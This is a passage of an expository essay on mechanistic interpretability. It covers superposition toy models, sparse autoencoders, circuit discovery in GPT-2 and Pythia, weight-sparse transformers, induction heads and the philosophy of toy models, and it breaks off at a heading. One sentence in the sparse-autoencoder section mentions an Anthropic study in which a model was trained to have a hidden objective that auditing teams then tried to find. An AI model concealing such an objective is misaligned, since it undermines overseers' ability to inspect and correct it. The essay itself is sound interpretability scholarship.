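The toy model's features are sparse, independent and linear. Sparsity is the safest of these assumptions. Most text has nothing to do with any particular person, place or programming language, and Elhage and colleagues note that language models store information about people who come up in fewer than one token in a million. Sparsity is harder to measure inside a network. Very few features in the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku were active on any one token, but this is partly because the replacement model's training penalised active features.

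Real features are not independent. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together in pictures, and so do related words in text. In the two-feature case, if both features are active on the same 5% of inputs, with unrelated strengths, opposite directions interfere every time the features are active. The loss then rises from 0.0008 to 0.0167, slightly worse than dropping a feature. Pointing both features the same way, so that the network stores their average, gives a loss of 0.0042. If the two features never occur together, opposite directions work perfectly.

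Elhage and colleagues also studied features that are not independent. Their networks tended to represent features that occur together at right angles, or in similar directions if there was no room, and mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. When two sets of ten correlated features shared ten dimensions, features within each set barely overlapped, and the interference was mostly between the sets. Superposition can therefore occur without independence, but the simple formulas for how much of it to expect no longer hold.

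Linearity is the assumption that each feature adds one fixed direction, scaled by the feature's strength, to a model's activations. Some evidence for it comes from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Changing a model's activations along a single direction also often has the expected effect on its output.

But some features, such as numbers that language models represent on circles, seem to need more than one direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that changing the position on such a circle changes the model's answers to questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

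The toy model can arrange seven features in a circle, but it cannot explain why a network would place the days of the week in calendar order. If the seven features are equally important, equally frequent and independent, swapping any two leaves the loss unchanged, so every order is equally good. The calendar order must come from relations between the days that the toy model leaves out. A network could still hold many such circles in overlapping planes, which would be a more general kind of superposition.

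### From overlap to a scaling law

A how-possibly explanation becomes more convincing if it predicts a number that researchers can check in real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives such a number from the toy model, as part of a candidate explanation of why a language model's loss falls as a power of its size.

In weak superposition, one of two regimes, the network stores the most frequent features well and ignores the others. The loss then comes from the ignored features, as in the explanation of scaling laws by the long tail of patterns in the data. It follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

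In strong superposition, the network gives every feature a direction, and the loss comes from overlaps. Take two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions, and choose the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them. The overlap is then one coordinate of the second direction. The squares of its m coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the average squared overlap is

1/m

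The loss depends on squared errors, so it should also fall as 1/m, and doubling the width should halve it. Arranging the directions cleverly can't do much better, because when there are far more directions than dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least about 1/m.

Liu and colleagues checked this with 10,240 features and widths m from 8 to 1,024. They fitted the loss to 1/m^a for three very different patterns of feature frequency and found exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, so the exponent depended on the data much less than in weak superposition. It rose above 1 only when a few features were far more common than the rest. To get strong superposition, they changed the training rule to push the length of every feature's direction towards 1. Language models are not trained with such a rule, and the paper does not establish why they would be in strong superposition without it.

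For the test on language models, Liu and colleagues treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction is the one that the model's last step uses to score that token. They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with up to about 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m. They then measured the loss on four collections of text and fitted

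L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the loss that does not depend on width, and can differ between families and between collections. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. From the published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. On the first figure, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width, where the theory predicts 50%.

This is impressive for a model with no attention and no text, but the overlaps are weak evidence, since random directions would also give 1/m. The exponent is better evidence, though both estimates are about two error margins below 1. The exponent is also not unique to superposition, since Liu and colleagues mention another toy model that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. In that model, many parts of a network do the same job, and their independent errors average out.

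Wider models in these families are also usually deeper, so the fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers choose model shapes for which the two sources of loss are about equal and shrink together. If so, the exponent for width would still be near 1, but this assumption about shapes is not part of the toy model.

Later work by Guo and colleagues adds that the loss falls as 1/m only above the critical width, and much more slowly below it. Nobody can calculate a language model's critical width, because we don't know how many features the model has or how many are active at once. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment that tests this part of the theory more directly. Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka trained narrow networks to imitate a language model, and below a certain width the loss stopped falling at a floor. That width followed the formula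 E ln(n/E).

A stronger test would be to train language models of the same width and depth with different amounts of superposition and compare their losses. Liu and colleagues point to nGPT, a design that keeps its vectors at length 1 and trains faster than a standard transformer. They interpret this as a benefit of superposition, but nGPT also differs in other ways that could explain the faster training.

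### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is real, a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, and someone who knew the list could read off which features are active. Elhage and colleagues proposed looking for it with sparse coding, an older technique for describing data as combinations of a few basic parts. In practice, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes an activation h and computes

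f = ReLU(Ah + c)
ĥ = Df + d

The list f is much longer than h. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λΣfᵢ, where the first term measures reconstruction error and the second, in this standard version, penalises the total activity in f. The columns of D are the proposed feature directions. The toy model compresses sparse features into fewer dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to reverse that compression.

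In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million entries in f on Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the entries responded to recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers choose the length of f in advance, so 34 million is not a count of the model's features.

Results since then have been mixed. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to help classify text in 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features detected harmful requests less reliably than an ordinary linear classifier when the test data differed from the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. But when Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it, sparse autoencoders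 were among the tools that helped.

These results mainly measure how useful sparse autoencoders are. An ordinary linear classifier can detect harmful requests because a single direction separates them from harmless ones, as we would expect if features are linear. A sparse autoencoder could do worse simply because it has not learned that direction well, so its failure on such a task is poor evidence against superposition.

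The success of sparse autoencoders is poor evidence for superposition too. The JPEG format compresses photographs well by describing small blocks of pixels as sums of a few waves, but this doesn't show that the photographed objects consist of waves. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The features were about as interpretable, by the usual automatic scores, as those from trained transformers. A high score can therefore reflect patterns in the text, and doesn't show that the network has learned to store those features.

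Researchers can test a tool separately from the theory behind it by using cases where the theory is true by construction. Anton Korznikov and colleagues did this in 2026 with artificial data made from known sparse features. Their sparse autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. The superposition model is useful for such tests because the right answer is known. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method that splits a network's weights into parts. The correct result is one part for each column of W.

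Some failures do provide information about the toy model's assumptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known problems with sparse autoencoders, including features that change with the seed and "absorption". In absorption, an entry that seems to detect words starting with S does not activate on some of them, such as "snake", because the entry for "snake" also represents the starting letter. If the two features have directions of length 1 at right angles, representing "snake" with both entries gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single merged entry gives √2, or about 1.41.

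Merging the two features helps because "snake" always starts with S. If the features were independent and rare, they would rarely occur together, and merging them would save almost nothing. Absorption is therefore a sign that real features lack the independence the toy model assumes, but it is compatible with superposition. The circles for weekdays similarly show where the assumption that features are single directions fails. Engels and colleagues found these circles by grouping the features of sparse autoencoders, which are built on that assumption.

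Instability across seeds is harder to interpret. When two autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different directions, either the network has no single fixed set of sparse directions or training does not reliably find it. The result with artificial data shows that training can miss most of such a set even when it exists.

The toy model also predicts that two overlapping features should interfere when both are active, and that the error should grow with their overlap. Researchers could test this without a complete list of features. They could look for pairs of well-understood directions in a language model, find text that activates both, and check whether the model makes the predicted mistakes. Removing the overlapping part of one direction should then correct those mistakes.

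## Minimal circuits

Researchers built the toy model of superposition from scratch, so they have to show separately that language models resemble it. A circuit is part of a real trained network, so they have to show a resemblance only when they use the circuit to explain other networks.

A minimal circuit lists the components that one network needs for one behaviour, whereas a minimal model in Batterman and Rice's sense comes with a demonstration that the differences between many systems don't affect what they have in common. If a network still works after an experimenter freezes most of its attention heads, that network doesn't need the frozen heads. The experiment gives no evidence about whether a wider network, or one trained on other text, would need the heads that remain.

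### Three tests for a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) proposed three tests of a circuit that researchers still use. Let M be the full network, C a circuit in it, and F(C) the average task score when everything outside C is ablated. C∖K is the circuit without the components in a set K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** for every set K of components in C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small, so the circuit and the network respond alike to damage.
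- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so v matters at least when K is missing.

Suppose a network contains two separate mechanisms, C₁ and C₂. With either one the network scores 4, and with neither it scores 0. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful. But if K is all of C₁, removing K from both the circuit and the network leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the network still has C₂ and scores 4. C₁ is therefore incomplete, and the complete circuit is C₁ and C₂ together. This combined circuit also passes the minimality test if every part of each mechanism is essential to that mechanism. Removing one part of C₁ makes no difference while C₂ is intact, but lowers the score by 4 once C₂ has been removed.

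More usually, a circuit is called minimal if nothing can be removed from it without losing the behaviour. The combined circuit is not minimal in this sense, because C₁ would still produce the behaviour if all of C₂ were deleted. C₁ and C₂ are each minimal on their own. Wang and colleagues' definition is useful for finding everything a network uses for a task, while the usual one is better for finding what would be enough.

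### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed these tests on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

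They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends to another along chosen routes. The replacement activity came from sentences with three unrelated names. They arrived at 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups:

| Type of head | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Marks the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
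| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", finds the first |
| Induction | 4 | Does the same by finding the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for "subject") | 4 | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Takes over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

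The circuit finds the repeated name, suppresses it and outputs the other one. The S-inhibition heads mostly receive information about the repeated name's position. Altering the information about where the first "John" was lowered the score by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

The circuit alone scored about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Completeness was harder to establish, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When randomly chosen sets of heads were knocked out of both the circuit and the model, their scores differed only slightly, but a search for the worst sets found a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the intact circuit's score. Every component passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the original.

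Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit with half as many heads and no backup or negative name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the simpler circuit. But it was the worse of the two, because when they removed random sets of heads, the simpler circuit failed much more often than the model did.

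Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers lowered the score by only 5%, because backup heads began to copy the name instead. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

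The circuit is also minimal only with respect to attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers in place. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those later layers together destroyed the ability.

### Scores that change with the ablation

Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its activity with an average over sentences of the same form that had three different names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods. The score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads. The version of this test that best matches the original hypothesis also distinguishes between word positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.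 The score fell when they used the activity from one other sentence instead of an average, and rose when they averaged over more sentences.

The result also depends on whether one averages the scores before or after dividing the circuit's score by the model's. If the model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 2, averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The percentages for individual prompts also varied widely, so a good average can come from large errors that cancel. A few were in the tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's own score was close to zero.

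Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its correct circuit was known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the connection's activity with its activity on another input of that length changes nothing, which suggests the connection is not part of the circuit, but setting the activity to zero destroys the information, which suggests that it is. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but all three were perfect once Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit that matched each method's kind of ablation.

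For the indirect-object circuit, mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zero ablation, it would also have to determine that a name is needed. This reply is convincing where two ablations correspond to different tasks. It does not cover the order of the arithmetic or the number of sentences averaged, because neither changes the network's task.

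*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a still larger effect in five Pythia models. Researchers often describe a circuit as a set of connections but test it with every outgoing connection of the chosen components left in place. Leaving them all in place raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen connections.

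### Many circuits in one network

Several circuits can pass an ablation test even when everyone agrees on how to do the ablation. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. In one network that computed XOR, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. When the researchers instead started from possible algorithms and looked for each one in the network, several fitted.

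It is easy to see how one circuit can have two readings. With inputs a and b, a network could compute XOR ("one but not both") as

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two brackets are never both true, so the last gate never receives two true signals when the network runs normally. OR and XOR give the same answer on every other combination, so the gate can be described as either. An experimenter could tell them apart by forcing both signals to be true.

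Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether different circuits in language models compute different things. In their copying task, the model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. They obtained 75 circuits from five models, using four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three runs for each combination.

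The search found a different circuit for each frequency band, with larger circuits for rare tokens. The connections that appeared in only one band's circuit also helped with tokens from other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits. The method did detect real differences in six small transformers trained to use two separate rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

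This is a good reply to part of the problem. It suggests that claims about what a network computes are safer than claims about exactly which connections do it. It helps less with the XOR networks, where the competing readings described different algorithms, and it does not make a single run of a search reliable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits from a common automatic method change markedly when researchers define the same behaviour with paraphrased prompts. It proposes a method with guarantees about how far a circuit stays the same when the examples change.

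Méloux and colleagues also considered the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold instead that a network has a single underlying explanation, which consists of its own computations. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the right outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer. Many of the 85 circuits might not meet the stricter standard of explanatory faithfulness.

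Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) adopt the distinction in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* but doubt that layers are the right units. A computation that takes several layers in one network can sometimes take one in another, so matching layer by layer would count differences that have nothing to do with the algorithm.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, too many to test one by one. There may not be a much faster way to search them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can solve every case of these versions in time polynomial in the network's size. The proofs cover networks of ordinary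 neurons, like those in a transformer's MLP layers.

A minimal circuit contains no smaller working circuit, while a minimum circuit is the smallest working circuit in the whole network. If component A can do a task alone, and B and C can do it only together, then B and C form a minimal circuit but A is the minimum. Many questions about such circuits remain hard even when the network has few layers. Many also remain hard when an approximate answer is enough, such as a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest.

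Removing components one at a time until any further removal causes an error can leave a circuit that is larger than necessary. Suppose that A adds 5 to the output, B subtracts 5 and C adds 1, and that the correct output is 1. Removing A gives −4, removing B gives 6 and removing C gives 0, so the procedure keeps all three, even though C alone gives the correct output. Real networks also have components that work against each other, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2.

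These results describe the worst case, and trained networks could be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues reply that the trouble existing methods have in practice suggests otherwise. They also show that some weaker questions are easy, such as finding a working circuit and identifying at least one neuron whose removal makes it fail, while accepting that other neurons in the circuit may be superfluous.

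If an experimenter deletes a network's neurons one by one, in any order, the behaviour must fail at some point, because the full network shows the behaviour and an empty one does not. Binary search finds such a point quickly, taking about 20 tests for a million neurons. Each test deletes the neurons up to the middle of the range where a change must lie, and the result halves that range.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which most existing algorithms lack. Without such guarantees, "the minimal circuit" usually means the smallest circuit that a particular search found.

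### Choosing between explanations

When several explanations pass the same tests, researchers need other reasons to prefer one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require any mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step and make testable predictions. They add criteria from several traditions in the philosophy of science, and treat simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important for choosing between explanations.

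A fruitful explanation correctly predicts data that nobody used to construct it, and Wang and colleagues' circuit has some success at this. The circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so they expected the model to make more errors if "Mary" also occurred twice. To test this, they added a short sentence about Mary just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

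An explanation E is hard to vary if small changes to it cannot raise

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where P(data | E) is the probability that E gives to the observations and k(E) is its complexity. With logarithms to base 2, both terms are in bits. Suppose that someone rescues an explanation by adding an exception that takes 10 bits to write down. If the exception makes the data eight times as probable, it gains only 3 bits, so the change makes the explanation worse.

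The list also includes co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation accounts for several observations together, beyond accounting for each separately:

log P(x₁, x₂ | E) − log P(x₁ | E) − log P(x₂ | E)

If E implies that two heads are either both active or both inactive, with equal probability, then it assigns probability ½ to each head being active and ½ to both being active. The probability of both being active would be only ¼ if the heads were independent, so E gains one bit from the connection between them.

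Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits well for tracing causes and making testable predictions, but poorly for co-explanation, unification and the use of general laws. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think there is no settled way to measure simplicity.

Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a required level of faithfulness and then choosing the shortest explanation that reaches it. If faithfulness meant only matching outputs, this rule would select the smaller circuit in GPT-2, which was shorter and closer to the model's output. They avoid this by requiring an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does.

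### Networks trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train a network whose circuits are small to begin with. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), using transformers that learned to predict Python code. After every training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and gradually shrinks, until in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few of the residual stream's channels (the individual numbers that make it up), which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

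The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program learned an on-off switch for every node, which could be a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. The program minimised both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were off stayed at their average activity over the training data. The team sought the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer.

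At any given loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
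2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The last token always sends the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result favours a double mark and a negative one favours a single mark.

Suppose the match between query and key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 at the other tokens, the head outputs about +0.98 or −0.98. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that the two neurons and the head's two channels have to the rest of the network.

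A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another responds only if the average is high enough. Because the signal is averaged, two open brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, the same as one among ten, so a long nested list should look like a short flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned network also makes this mistake as lists get longer. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused it to close a flat list with two brackets.

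### Does a sparse network explain a dense one?

Sparse networks are too inefficient to replace ordinary dense ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The value of sparse networks for understanding commercial models therefore depends on whether they work the same way as dense ones.

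The team trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with "bridges", which translate each network's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewarded accurate translation and also rewarded matching the dense network's output in hybrid runs, which start in one network and continue in the other.

The researchers then gave both networks a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and changed the sparse network's signal for the type of mark from double to single. When they translated this change into the dense network, its probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

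The dense network evidently has and uses a direction that tracks the type of quotation mark. But almost any method of closing strings would need such a direction, so the experiment doesn't show that the dense network uses the same two steps. The bridged sparse network had also learned to imitate the dense one, as a replacement model does, so some agreement between them was to be expected.

The mistake with long lists is better evidence, because dense models of similar ability also make it and no bridge was involved. But other methods of counting brackets might also fail on long lists. Adding unmatched open brackets before a long nested list would be a stricter test. If a dense model takes an average, the extra brackets should correct its mistake.

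Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense transformers share circuit motifs. For now, a sparse circuit is a precise how-possibly explanation of what a dense network does. Forcing most weights to zero could also change which algorithm a network learns, much as fixing the attention weights did in the small networks that add.

### Circuits across tasks, prompts and sizes

Some circuits extend beyond the task in which researchers found them. In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues compared the circuits that GPT-2 medium uses for the indirect-object task and for a question about the colour of one object in a list. About 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same. On the colour task, though, the heads that should suppress wrong answers did not. When the researchers made four heads behave as they do in the indirect-object task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.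 This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap alone, because the researchers used their knowledge of one circuit to repair the other.

Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit on prompts that repeat both names. The simple algorithm removes every repeated name, so it should have no name left to output on these prompts, but Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 77% of the time. Nainani and colleagues found that the model reused all of the circuit's heads and added only some connections from the input. The isolated circuit did better than the full model on these prompts.

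This may be partly because Wang and colleagues kept the heads that detect repetition only at the second "John", so the isolated circuit does not detect the repetition at the second "Mary". The components therefore generalised better than the three-step description of them. Someone relying on that description would wrongly predict that GPT-2 fails, and someone who tested only the isolated circuit would overestimate how well GPT-2 performs.

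Curt Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for several tasks through training in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities and the kinds of attention head behind them appeared after similar amounts of text, regardless of model size. Individual heads sometimes lost a role and others took it over, but the algorithm stayed the same. For these tasks, researchers can therefore expect an algorithm found in one Pythia model to apply to another, though the heads that carry it out may differ.

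All these models share an architecture and training data. Sun and Toneva's test found low average similarity between Pythia and GPT-2 models on the indirect-object task, which limits how far the explanation extends beyond one model family.

### Induction heads

Researchers have followed the induction head across more models than any other circuit motif. Barez and colleagues use it as a case study three times, for features, circuits and changes during training. An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, a head in an earlier layer has marked "Curie" as the word that follows "Marie". The induction head uses that mark to locate "Curie" and copies it to the output. This requires two heads in different layers, so a standard one-layer transformer cannot do it.

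In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later words in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when most of the improvement on this measure also occurred.

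Timing alone is weak evidence, since many things change early in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the models' design so that each token's key also included information about the token before it. One-layer models could then form induction heads, and they too showed the sudden improvement. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

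In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested the claim with ablations in 12 models that ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activity represents the task a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this activity to an unrelated prompt tends to make the model perform the task there too.

Yin and Steinhardt gave the models a few worked examples of a task and a new case to complete. Removing the function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing the induction heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads belonged to both groups. When the researchers left those in place and removed only the other induction heads, accuracy fell much less.

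The two studies partly measured different things. Copying a name from earlier in a text lowers the loss on later words, but it does not help a model give the opposite of a word that appears in none of the examples. Olsson and colleagues' claim may still be largely right for their own measure, but it now looks wrong, or at least very incomplete, as an explanation of how large models learn a task from examples. However, ablation could understate the importance of induction heads if other heads take over from them, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2.

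Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training and found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. They suggest that the simpler mechanism helps a network to learn the more complex one. A circuit found in a small or partly trained model could therefore describe a large model well early in its training but poorly once training is finished.

An induction head can also play different roles in different tasks within the same trained network. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the induction heads pass the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads instead of supplying the next word. A new model that contains induction heads can therefore probably match and copy repeated patterns, but researchers still have to test what it uses that ability for.

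## Whether neural networks have the theory that toy models need

Researchers have to test what induction heads do in each new model because they have no general theory that predicts it. Astronomers, by contrast, can treat the Sun and one planet as if nothing else existed, then use Newtonian mechanics to calculate the error this introduces. According to Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, what people can learn from a toy model depends partly on whether such a theory supports it.

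### Embedded and autonomous toy models

A toy model is embedded if it is a model of a framework theory, a well-confirmed general theory whose laws hold in the model. For example, Newton's laws hold in the model of the Sun and one planet, and they imply that the planet's orbit is an ellipse if nothing else pulls on it. Other bodies do pull on it, but astronomers can use the same laws to estimate how much. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and at its closest it is about four times as far from the Earth as the Sun is. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so Jupiter's pull on the Earth is at most about 1/16,000 of the Sun's. An astronomer who needs a more accurate orbit can add Jupiter to the model and apply the same laws.

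Autonomous toy models have no framework theory. Examples are Schelling's checkerboard and a model of money by Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko. The money model treats people who trade like colliding gas molecules. Two people chosen at random pool their money, then one takes a random share and the other takes the rest. If they start with 30 and 70 and the share is 0.2, they end with 20 and 80. After many exchanges, most people have little and a few have a lot, in roughly the proportions found in many real economies. The mathematics comes from the physics of gases, which is not a well-confirmed theory of trade.

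Reutlinger and colleagues hold that a scientist has how-actually understanding of something if a model gives a how-actually explanation of it that the scientist can grasp. How-possibly understanding works the same way with a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation has to be at least approximately true, which is awkward for toy models because they contain assumptions that everyone knows are false. One of several solutions philosophers have suggested is to remove the false assumptions, as an astronomer does by adding Jupiter to a model that left it out, but this needs a theory to guide the corrections.

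Another option is to read a false assumption as a true statement about what doesn't matter. The checkerboard leaves out income, so on this reading it implies that income makes no difference to segregation, which is doubtful. A toy model could also describe how a system would behave if nothing interfered. The checkerboard may well be right about a city where preferences were the only influence. But applying it to a real city requires knowing how preferences combine with income and housing policy, and sociologists have no laws for this like the ones physicists have for combining forces.

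Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that some autonomous models, including these two, give only how-possibly understanding, though they still think it is worth having. The model of money led to a version in which people keep part of their money out of each exchange, and this version fits real incomes better. But making an autonomous model more realistic can make it harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, based on demographic data, and probably no one can grasp such a model as a whole.

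### An argument for scepticism

This distinction suggests an argument against toy models of neural networks:

1. A toy model gives how-actually understanding only if it is embedded in a well-confirmed framework theory.
2. Deep learning has no such theory.
3. Therefore toy models of neural networks show only what is possible.

The first premise goes further than Reutlinger and colleagues do. They argue that an embedded model gives how-actually understanding if the theory can justify its idealisations, and that some autonomous models don't give such understanding, which leaves open that others might.

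Nguyen (2020), in *It's Not a Game*, argues that a model can represent its target accurately without resembling it. On his account, accuracy depends on how people interpret the model, as a map's accuracy depends on its key. The checkerboard is wrong if read as a description of how people in Philadelphia decide to move house, but it could be right about Philadelphia and many other cities if read as the claim that mild preferences tend to push a city towards segregation. On this view, toy models give up precision for generality. Nguyen thinks his own examples, including a well-known model of predators and prey, plausibly give how-actually explanations.

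But Verreault-Julien (2023) argues in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* that a toy model may accurately represent both a phenomenon and what supposedly explains it, yet give only a possible explanation. For example, people in a segregated city might have mild preferences of the kind Schelling described, even though redlining caused the segregation. Similarly, a layer of a language model could contain both overlapping features and neurons with mixed meanings, without the overlap being the reason for the mixed meanings.

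Such cases lack evidence about causes, and a framework theory is only one way to get it. Nanda and colleagues had no general theory of deep learning when they explained how their small transformer adds modulo 113. They removed parts of the computation and observed the effects, which gave them good evidence of how that network works. The first premise is therefore false as stated.

A weaker version is more plausible. Without a framework theory, an explanation extends only to cases where someone has tested it or where there is another good reason to expect the same result. The astronomer doesn't need to observe a new planet to know roughly how much Jupiter will disturb it. Nobody can similarly calculate how much the correlations between real features will change the superposition model's predictions for a language model that nobody has examined.

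### Known equations

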